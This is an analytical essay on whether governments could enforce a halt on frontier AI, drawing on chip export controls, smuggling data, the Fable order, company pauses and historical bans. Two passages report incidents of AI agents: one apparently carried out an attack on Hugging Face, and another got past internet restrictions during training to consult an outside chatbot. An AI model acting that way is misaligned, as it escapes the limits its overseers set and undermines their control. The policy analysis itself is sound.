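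There were also signs that customers might switch to other models. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use models whose weights they could run themselves (Lawfare). This doesn't prove that customers switched, but it happened within weeks of a very short ban, and a long halt would give foreign suppliers a much stronger selling point.

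### The bureau that controls chips

The American controls on AI chips have lasted since 2022, so they are better evidence about whether a government can sustain a restriction. They fall short of a halt because American companies can still train whatever they like. But enforcing them involves many of the tasks a halt would require, such as tracking chips and deciding who may have them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces US export controls on AI chips. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, describe it as a 500-person agency that also covers commercial aircraft and many other goods. Its 2026 budget is $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). In July, Kessler (2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*) told Congress that the enforcement unit gets $122 million of this and has 299 positions,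 including 25 for officials stationed abroad. He said the unit was "spread too thin" and should be orders of magnitude larger. He asked for $301 million and 669 positions.

Those figures suggest that the AI inspectorate sketched earlier was too cheap. It assumed $200,000 per employee, but Kessler's request works out at

$$\frac{\$301\ \text{million}}{669}\approx \$450{,}000\ \text{per position},$$

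and at that rate the same inspectorate would cost about $675 million a year instead of $300 million. (Agents who build criminal cases probably cost more than people who count chips, so the true figure may be somewhere in between.)

The bureau has been losing staff while its work has grown. It has lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported by Tom's Hardware. The average wait for a licence rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. More than 20 people familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg about its difficulties. Kessler reportedly insisted on examining nearly every application himself, and he had told companies to "simply call him" to get a licence approved.

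Licensing causes much of this. BIS processed 30,500 licences in 2025, but a flat ban on frontier training would leave it almost none to process. Critics of permit systems who warn about favouritism also have in mind cases like an official approving licences by telephone.

Kessler can cite a rise in the penalties the bureau imposed, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the largest recent settlements he listed concerned chipmaking equipment and design software. Unlike many smugglers, companies that sell these products have an address, accounts and a reputation to protect.

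### Smuggled chips and approved ones

American officials now think smugglers have brought at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays another Bloomberg report. That is near the bottom of the range Scher and colleagues gave. Washington approved far more chips than that for sale to Chinese companies.

| How the chips reached Chinese buyers, or could | Number | What the number leaves out |
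| --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggled, by US officials' estimate reported in October 2026 | At least 115,000 | It is a minimum |
| Smuggled, by Scher and colleagues' estimate of 2025 | 100,000 to 1 million H100s | The range is very wide |
| Approved by Washington from December 2025 to May 2026 | About 880,000 | Approvals, so the number delivered may be lower |

The approved chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026)). They are less advanced than the best chips on sale, but an H200 can do about as many operations a second as an H100 and has more memory. In six months, the US government approved the sale of more than seven times as many chips as its officials' minimum estimate of the total smuggled. Even if smugglers had brought in a million H100s, the approved sales would nearly match them.

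Even a small share of the world's chips could threaten a halt. The 115,000 smuggled chips are about 0.6% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide, but OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on little more than 100,000, by Fithian's estimate. The smuggled chips are probably scattered across many sites, and some are older than the ones OpenAI used, but someone who brought most of them together could still attempt a frontier run.

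US prosecutors have brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases (GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*). In the largest, they charged three people over sales of servers worth about $2.5 billion. A Texas case last year involved $160 million worth of chips. On 1 October, federal agents arrested a man over servers containing $300 million worth of chips. Taiwanese authorities charged several people in August over 74 servers worth about $40 million. Many of these allegations have not yet been proved in court.

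The size of the largest case is mildly encouraging for a government with few investigators, because a few large schemes are easier to find than thousands of small ones. At the price that Scher and colleagues give for an H100, $2.5 billion would buy up to 80,000 of them. GZERO values the servers that allegedly went to China at $510 million, which would buy about 16,000. On either figure, one group would account for a noticeable part of the officials' minimum.

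But investigators have often been slow. American authorities have spent more than two years examining whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, diverted chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the American government did not put the company on a trade blacklist until late November 2026, about 17 months later.

### Rules that tightened and loosened

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* compares the export rules to the US tax code because both are complex and change often. Some of the main changes since 2022 tightened the rules, and others loosened them.

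| Date | What the US government did | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August to October 2022 | Restricted Nvidia's best chips, then advanced chips in general | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covered more chips, and sales to the Middle East | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announced a worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce that rule, days before it took effect | Looser |
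| November 2025 | Suspended for a year a rule covering firms part-owned by blacklisted ones | Looser |
| Around December 2025 | Let Nvidia apply to sell H200s to China | Looser |
| Mid-2026 | Gave the Emirati company G42 access to advanced chips without a licence | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licences for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Tighter |

The government took 18 months to replace the rule it had dropped in May 2025. During that time, companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence, and Chinese firms could legally rent the computers built with them. S&P Global reports that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The November rules also require certain overseas data centres to identify their users, which would have been much easier before the centres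 filled up.

The bureau also stopped adding names to its blacklist. It had added more than 460 in each of 2022 and 2023, but it added none for at least nine months after 9 October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Reuters reported in June that the administration had held off blacklisting more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks.

Most of these failures came from a lack of political will. A bureau with three times the staff would still have approved the H200 sales, because Trump wanted them. Kessler told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Limited capacity mattered more in the licence delays, the leads that were not followed up and probably the Megaspeed investigation.

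Even so, the controls seem to have had some effect. Smugglers would not take such risks if Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted, and the leading American labs still have far more compute than the Chinese ones. Some of that gap comes from American companies' greater wealth, and nobody can say exactly how much comes from the controls. If the controls caused even a modest part of it, they slowed Chinese labs despite the smuggling.

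### Texas and the grid

The August 2026 pause in Texas restricted data centres through their electricity supply. A large data centre needs approval before it can connect to the grid, so a state can delay new ones using officials it already employs. Those officials need to know how much power a building will draw, but not what its chips will compute.

A pause on approvals leaves connected data centres running, so it can't interrupt a training run and affects frontier AI only from the time the delayed buildings would have opened. Developers can respond by building in another state or generating power on site, though both take time and money. The pause is also imprecise, because a grid connection looks the same whether the customer will train a frontier model or store hospital records.

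Texas has a more direct power over electricity in an emergency. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, new customers drawing 75 megawatts or more must be able to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. At the rate used earlier, 75 megawatts would run about 75,000 H100s. Lawmakers wrote the rule to prevent blackouts, and using it to stop training would need different legal authority, but some of the switches needed for a halt will exist anyway.

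### When companies stopped themselves

The companies' own pauses are better evidence of how quickly training can stop. After OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that it paused training of models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

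OpenAI paused training again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by the 25th it had announced a wider pause covering its most capable models wherever they could use tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

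Stopping a training run is technically simple because runs are routinely interrupted anyway. Chips fail constantly when thousands work together, so the software regularly saves a copy of the model to restart from. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of one run, or more than eight a day. A company that decides to stop a run can do so within minutes and lose very little work.

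For the same reason, it can restart almost as easily, and so can a company that stopped only because the government told it to. An official who confirms on Monday that a run has stopped can't know whether it is still stopped on Tuesday unless somebody stays to watch or the chips are off.

The pauses also depended on the companies' own judgment. OpenAI decided which training to stop and when it was safe to resume, and the public mostly had to take its word for both. Its first pause covered only part of its training. A company under a legal halt would know its systems just as well, but would be much less willing to use that knowledge to restrict itself.

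### How the cases compare

| Case | Speed | Precision | Expertise officials needed | Evasion | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable order | Under five hours from the letter | Poor, since Americans lost access too | Little to give the order, much to judge the flaw | None reported by Anthropic, but similar abilities remained in other models | 18 days |
| Chip controls | Months or years | Good on paper, with many exceptions | Much, for licences and investigations | At least 115,000 chips smuggled, plus legal renting abroad | Since 2022, with repeated reversals |
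| Texas pause | Immediate for approvals, slow to affect training | Poor, since a grid connection does not reveal the work | Little | Building elsewhere or generating power on site | Began in August 2026 |
| Companies' own pauses | Minutes to stop a run, days or weeks to decide | Good, since staff know what each run does | Much, but the companies already had it | Hard for outsiders to check | Two weeks to several weeks for the summer pauses |

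The Fable order and the companies' pauses support the view that even a weak government could stop the leading American companies for a short time. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and OpenAI could stop its most important work without damaging it. AI Futures Project claims that the US government could arrange a domestic pause with almost no preparation. That looks reasonable on this evidence, provided Congress supplies the legal authority.

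The chip controls give some support to the view that a halt could work even if it leaked. The government missed a lot of chips, and China still ended up with far less compute than America. But the controls make a halt look easier than it would be, because slowing a rival is a more modest aim than preventing anyone from building a dangerous system. China is still training powerful models with the chips it has. A leak of 115,000 chips hardly affects an American lead, but it might be enough to ruin a halt.

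There is less evidence that a badly enforced restriction makes the remaining work more dangerous. Chinese firms rented computers in countries the rules did not cover, and foreign suppliers tried to attract Fable's users. Both are examples of displacement, but neither shows that the displaced work was less careful than the work it replaced.

The Fable order is the best support for critics who fear misuse of government power. The government acted after a call from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic but also sold its own AI services. It gave no public standard for the order, and senior officials already disliked Anthropic. This doesn't prove a bad motive, since Amazon also stood to lose money from the ban. On chip controls, a company pushed in the other direction when Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for looser rules. Trump then allowed the H200 sales, although he may have wanted them anyway.

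The argument for building capacity first fits both federal examples fairly well. With a tested procedure for judging safeguards, officials might have asked Anthropic for a better classifier without taking the model away from everyone. The bureau would have had less to reconstruct in November 2026 if it had an earlier record of who was using overseas data centres. But more staff would not have prevented the reversals of 2025, and the administration was approving hundreds of thousands of chips for China while asking Congress to more than double the enforcement unit's budget.

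## What earlier bans and moratoriums show

The chip controls are four years old and the Fable order lasted 18 days, so neither is good evidence of whether a government can hold back a valuable technology for decades. Older restrictions on nuclear power, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and the editing of human embryos are better evidence. Their results range from near-total success to a treaty that one of its main sponsors broke from the start.

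### Nuclear power in the United States

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, responds to Barnett's claim that a long halt would need a police state. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. That person might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a world dictatorship. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then three years old, kept adding safety rules until new plants cost too much to build, and the rest of the economy went on growing. Heninger thinks regulation could stifle AI in the same way while ordinary life continues.

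Heninger and Barnett disagree less than they seem to. According to Heninger, Barnett accepts that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years and thinks that only a far longer halt would need more drastic measures. Most of Heninger's own examples lasted about 50 years.

His dates are slightly unfair, as he admits in a footnote, because they compare the start of construction on one plant in 1978 with the completion of another in 2023. Builders also finished a Tennessee reactor in 2016 that they had started in 1973. Still, Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* reports that customers cancelled orders for 120 reactors between 1972 and 1982, and that nobody in the United States started building one between 1978 and 2013.

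No federal law banned new nuclear reactors in the United States, but AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Heninger, describes "almost a de facto moratorium" on them. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated US nuclear power before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had not set out to stop the industry. According to an NRC history, the AEC both promoted nuclear power and policed it. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested an emergency cooling system on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the core. The AEC tried to keep this quiet, even from the congressional committee that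 oversaw it, and hurried out interim safety rules. When the news emerged, critics demanded a halt to licensing and the closure of the 11 plants then operating, and the AEC lost credibility that the industry badly needed.

How much of the slowdown was due to regulation is disputed. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that utilities had already deferred 70 reactors by September 1974, more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Demand for electricity had dropped and capital was expensive. The Atomic Energy Commission's explanation of rising costs in 1973, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, lists licensing delays alongside late equipment, scarce skilled labour and inflation.

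*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traced 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Between 1976 and 2017, direct interference from safety work accounted for about 30% of the rise in the cost of the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor. Bad management also raised costs. According to interviews from the period, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because crews got in each other's way.

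The model in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) attributes 22.2% of cost overruns to the regulator and 40.6% to the design and management team. But it compares a well-run project with a mediocre one from the same year, 1987, so it leaves out any rule that made both more expensive. The omitted costs could be large. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that the real costs of regulation are built into the reactors, such as the EPR, a French design with two containment systems and four independent backup cooling systems.

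Some of the rules had good reasons behind them. Cato Institute's *would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy* mentions a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that burned a room full of cables. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* still calls the rise in American costs a policy choice, because several other countries avoided it. Regulation was probably a major cause, but the industry was already losing customers. Frontier AI companies are not losing customers, so the nuclear case is less encouraging for a halt than Heninger suggests.

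Much of the activity moved to other countries, though none of it in secret. France, for example, gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. It is also unclear whether the restraint did any good. AI Impacts estimates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year in direct costs and prevent around 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. A country can evidently hold back a useful technology for decades even when doing so is a mistake.

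The restraint is now weakening because powerful customers want the electricity. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that governments are undermining nuclear regulation to power AI. In March 2026 the NRC finalised a more flexible licensing system. Only two plants had won approval under the old one since 1989, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency proposed a 553-page rewrite of its reactor licensing rules that summer. The agency is also losing its most experienced staff, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* says the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more posts.

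### Nuclear weapons

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from acquiring nuclear weapons. The barred members must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it.

The agency does this with a surprisingly small staff. In the early 2020s it had roughly 300 inspectors and spent around €150 million a year on these checks. They covered about 1,300 sites, and inspectors spent some 14,000 days a year in the field, so an average site got

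$$\frac{14{,}000}{1{,}300}\approx 11\ \text{inspector-days a year}.$$

The AI inspectorate sketched earlier would need about 1,000 inspectors for only 100 sites. The IAEA can manage with fewer because its inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, seal the containers and check the seals on their next visit. A data centre could begin a forbidden training run an hour after the inspectors left, and there would be no missing material to alert them when they returned.

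In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined the treaty.

Nuclear inspectors have missed some violations and caught others. During the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists ran a weapons programme partly from the same site. The programme's full extent came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, but signing it is voluntary. In North Korea, laboratory analysis in 1992 showed that the government had separated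 plutonium more often than it admitted, but the country still went on to build a bomb. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts in 2003 helped to expose Libya's programme.

Countries that do not want a bomb are more likely to sign the treaty, so it is difficult to tell how much of the restraint is due to the treaty itself. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and concluded that membership did reduce the spread of weapons. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), gives much of the credit to American threats, sanctions and promises of protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. The small inspectorate therefore had the support of a superpower, and a weak government enforcing an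 AI halt abroad would need a similarly powerful ally.

Enforcement can also make the work that continues more dangerous. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq's leaders began a secret and more determined weapons programme. This is better evidence of that risk than anything from the chip controls.

Heninger calls the nuclear evidence mixed and says that only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently. He concludes that governments can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop other countries from copying it. If he is right, this favours a halt, because it would try to prevent systems that nobody has built yet. But a halt on superintelligence could not allow even one exception, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts five nuclear powers.

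### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it created no inspectorate. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. The convention had no permanent staff of its own until 2006, when governments gave it a support unit of three people.

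The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official text of the Biological Weapons Convention. Yet soon after signing, it began a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed around 60,000 people. It was probably the largest such programme in history, so the violation went far beyond leakage.

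The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Matthew Meselson and colleagues could investigate only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Western governments learned how large the programme was when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

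Tens of thousands of people were involved in the programme, but it took about 15 years for one of them to defect and tell the West about it. This is worrying for anyone who expects staff to expose a secret AI project. The comparison applies mainly to authoritarian states, since an American engineer could speak out at much less risk.

The Biological Weapons Convention may still have done some good. No country openly has a biological weapons programme, and few seem to have tried to build a large one in secret. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), finds that secrecy slowed such programmes, because scientists who cannot talk to each other solve problems more slowly. But the United States had given up its own programme in 1969, so when the Soviet Union cheated, it had a monopoly. This did the United States little harm because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.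 A country that halted AI while its rival cheated might have no comparable deterrent.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these bans. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Governments first agreed to halve production, then to end it by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. They have since eliminated nearly 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

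The Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs with little central administration. The treaty has a small secretariat in Nairobi, and each country reports its own production and trade. A fund that has paid out roughly $4 billion since 1991 helps poorer countries convert factories and employ officials. A few large chemical companies made most CFCs and could sell the replacements. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply.

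Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, after taxes and the phase-out had raised prices. The best-known violation involved CFC-11, which foam makers had used to blow bubbles into insulation. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so emissions should have kept falling as the remaining CFC-11 leaked out of old foam. But Stephen Montzka and colleagues found in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018) that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012.

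Scientists measuring the air at remote stations found that emissions of CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol had banned, were rising. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then contacted Chinese foam factories, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

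The unexpected 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year was under 4% of peak emissions, which were roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s. The partial ban still did a great deal of good. A simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) suggests that without any controls, two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

Violations of an AI halt would be harder to detect than banned CFC-11 emissions. CFC-11 mixes into the whole atmosphere, where anyone with the right instrument can measure it, but a training run leaves no equivalent trace. Even with that advantage, scientists took about five years to publish evidence of the emissions, and a secret AI project that ran that long could outlast the halt.

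### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these countries, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it.

The American ban on clinical trials of heritable embryo editing costs almost nothing to run. Since late 2015, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to spend money on considering applications for these trials. A trial is illegal without the agency's consent, so no official has to judge whether a particular edit is safe. A government could halt frontier AI development in the same way, by forbidding a regulator to spend money on considering applications for new models, but it would still need someone to look for developers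 who never applied.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines prohibited this but carried no serious penalty. He had used forged ethics documents, and some scientists abroad had known of his plans but had not publicly warned about them. A reporter from *MIT Technology Review* exposed the project after finding records in a Chinese register of clinical trials. A third edited child was born the next year. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

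Only three children are known to have been born with edited genomes despite the ban on heritable genome editing. Other scientists condemned the experiment that produced them almost unanimously, and a Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 is not known to have carried them out. The ban probably did good by sparing other children the risks of an immature technique.

But demand for embryo editing has been weak, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by testing their embryos and choosing a healthy one. No large industry has yet opposed the ban. Demand may be growing, since a San Francisco start-up called Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

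### What made enforcement cheap

The bans that needed few officials had some features in common. When there are few producers, a government has fewer people to watch, and visible inputs make cheating harder to hide. Good substitutes and weak demand reduce the reward for cheating. Stigma within a profession leads colleagues to do some of the enforcement that officials would otherwise do.

| Case | Few producers | Visible inputs | Substitutes | Weak demand | Stigma |
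| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Coal and gas | Partly | Weak |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | An ally's protection, for some | No | Partly |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Nuclear weapons, for some | Mostly | Strong, except in secret programmes |
| CFCs | Yes | Emissions, but not factories | Yes | Partly | Weak |
| Gene-edited babies | No | No | Embryo testing | So far | Strong |
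| Frontier AI | Yes, for chips | Chips, but not their use | Partly | No | Weak |

No ban in the table had every advantage. Genome editing needs only an ordinary fertility clinic, but stigma and low demand have kept it rare. Demand for nuclear weapons is high, but the materials are hard to make and a superpower has helped to keep other countries from getting them. Biological weapons had no visible inputs and the ban on them had no inspectors, so the one government that badly wanted them was able to build them.

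The factor that most favours a halt to frontier AI is its small number of key producers, which include ASML, TSMC and a few leading labs. Heninger adds that centres of innovation are hard to build, so when regulation destroys one, it does not usually reappear in another country. During the pandemic, for example, Russia and China approved vaccines before the West did, but he says those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research stayed in the West. This is less reassuring for AI, because China already has its own centre. Controlling producers also comes late, because millions of chips are already in use.

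The inputs to AI development are only partly visible, because observers can't tell from a data centre what its chips are doing. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, contrasts this with a nuclear plant, whose construction everyone soon notices.

DuPont accepted the end of CFCs more easily because it had replacement refrigerants to sell. Existing models would be a fairly good substitute if frontier AI development were halted, since companies could keep selling them and people could keep using them. But a replacement refrigerant does roughly the same job as a CFC, whereas an existing model is a poor substitute if a competitor or an enemy army has a better one.

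AI scores worst on demand. Heninger argued in 2023 that politicians could not know whether AI would deliver the promised riches, and that the promises sounded much like the hype around any other technology. That argument looks much weaker now that investors value Anthropic at $965 billion and the Pentagon wants its models enough to threaten the company. One reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* had already objected that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year, so its benefits arrive far sooner than a nuclear plant's and politicians will be slower to give them up. AI companies can also charge for most of what they produce, whereas much of the benefit of nuclear power, as Korzekwa notes, is cleaner air, which no utility can charge for.

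Stigma against frontier AI development might grow. Hinton and Bengio have signed a call for prohibition, and Korzekwa thinks that scientists have unusual influence over a technology in its early stages. Research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight was close to taboo until the prominent chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. This example shows scientists' influence, but also how quickly a taboo can collapse. AI is no longer in its early stages, and many people have built careers on it. Training a record-breaking model is likely to earn an engineer a raise, rather than appall colleagues as He Jiankui's work did.

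A partial ban may also be much less effective for AI than for earlier technologies. The harm from CFCs grows with the amount released, and two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a ban that stops 96% of such an activity removes most of the harm. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even a ban as successful as the one on CFCs would not be enough. If the danger comes instead from many separate systems and accidents, a partial halt would reduce harm in much the same way as the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs.

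### Bans that people forget

These five cases are skewed toward successes because Heninger looked for technologies that people had resisted. Bans that collapse quickly attract less attention. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. They tried to renew the ban in 1907, but several major powers refused, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya. The same conference banned shells designed to spread poison gas, but the ban did not cover gas cylinders, which Germany used to release chlorine at Ypres in 1915.

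Suppose governments attempt 20 bans, of which 5 work and 15 fail. If people later remember all 5 successes but only 5 of the failures, bans will seem to work half the time, when the true rate is a quarter.

Some restrictions end early because people decide they have served their purpose. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists as examples the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which scientists imposed on themselves, and the 2014 American pause on funding research that could make viruses more dangerous. Both ended within a few years. But Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. A government that announces a temporary halt on AI can't be sure whether the halt will end or become permanent.

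Technologies that nobody pursued are even harder to count. Heninger's examples include cloning the most effective soldiers, and Project Orion, a plan to drive spacecraft with nuclear explosions. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space helped end Orion. Armies had little reason to try cloning, because cloned soldiers would take about 18 years to grow up and might not want to fight, so the absence of cloned soldiers is hardly evidence that bans work. Very successful restraints may also go uncounted, because a taboo strong enough that nobody even starts leaves historians no accident, defector or trial to write about.

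## How long an imperfect halt would hold

A ban on training above a fixed amount of compute weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. The Montreal Protocol does not weaken in this way, since a factory needs as much CFC-11 to make a foam panel today as it did in 1990. People who agree about how much a government would miss on the first day of a halt can therefore still disagree about whether the halt would last one year or ten.

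### Why a compute threshold weakens

Suppose a government forbids training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a legal run could produce a model that would have needed 27 times the limit when the law passed. The government would by then have to lower the limit to about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP to keep permitted models as weak as it intended.

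MIRI's draft treaty lets owners keep small clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites. At the same rate of progress, that allowance would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI says rules based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

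Developers are also learning to spread a training run over several sites. Chips in a run have to exchange a lot of data, so companies have usually put them in one building or a few. Newer methods require less data exchange. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect distributed training to become practical for a government that is willing to pay somewhat more for its run. Inspectors would then have to worry about the total number of hidden chips, even if no single site was large. One remedy the paper discusses is to restrict the data that can enter or leave a cluster, so that the cluster can send answers to users but can't usefully join a bigger run.

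Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. Peter Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either. Once a company has trained such a model, governments have to monitor what people run as well as what they train, even on very small clusters.

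Once a company has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, even one it never releases, nobody has a way to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A halt is therefore much easier to enforce if it starts before anyone trains such a model.

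### What governments could get back

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | What governments would have lost |
| --- | --- |
| Reversible | Monitoring equipment they can trust, other countries' consent to inspections, credible penalties, and freedom from AI companies' political influence |
| Difficult | Track of existing or new chips, protection against distributed training, working limits on research, public support, and a world in which an agreement between the US and China would be enough |
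| Almost impossible | The need for a lot of compute, once better methods exist, and a world in which nobody has trained or released a catastrophically dangerous model |

Barnett rates most of the political losses as reversible and most of the losses that involve knowledge or software as permanent. The ratings are his own judgment, and he works for an organisation that wants a halt. The pattern is still plausible, because a government can replace a corrupt inspector but can't make thousands of researchers forget a training method.

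He also argues that governments may not notice when it has become too late to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can be sure what a model will be able to do until it has been built. He concludes that governments should act early, but he mostly recommends modest steps, such as tracking chips and making companies report what their models can do. The same uncertainty is a weaker argument for an immediate halt, which would give up far more if the danger turned out to be distant.

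### What inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping registered chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go to registered sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first job to become impossible as dangerous training takes less compute.

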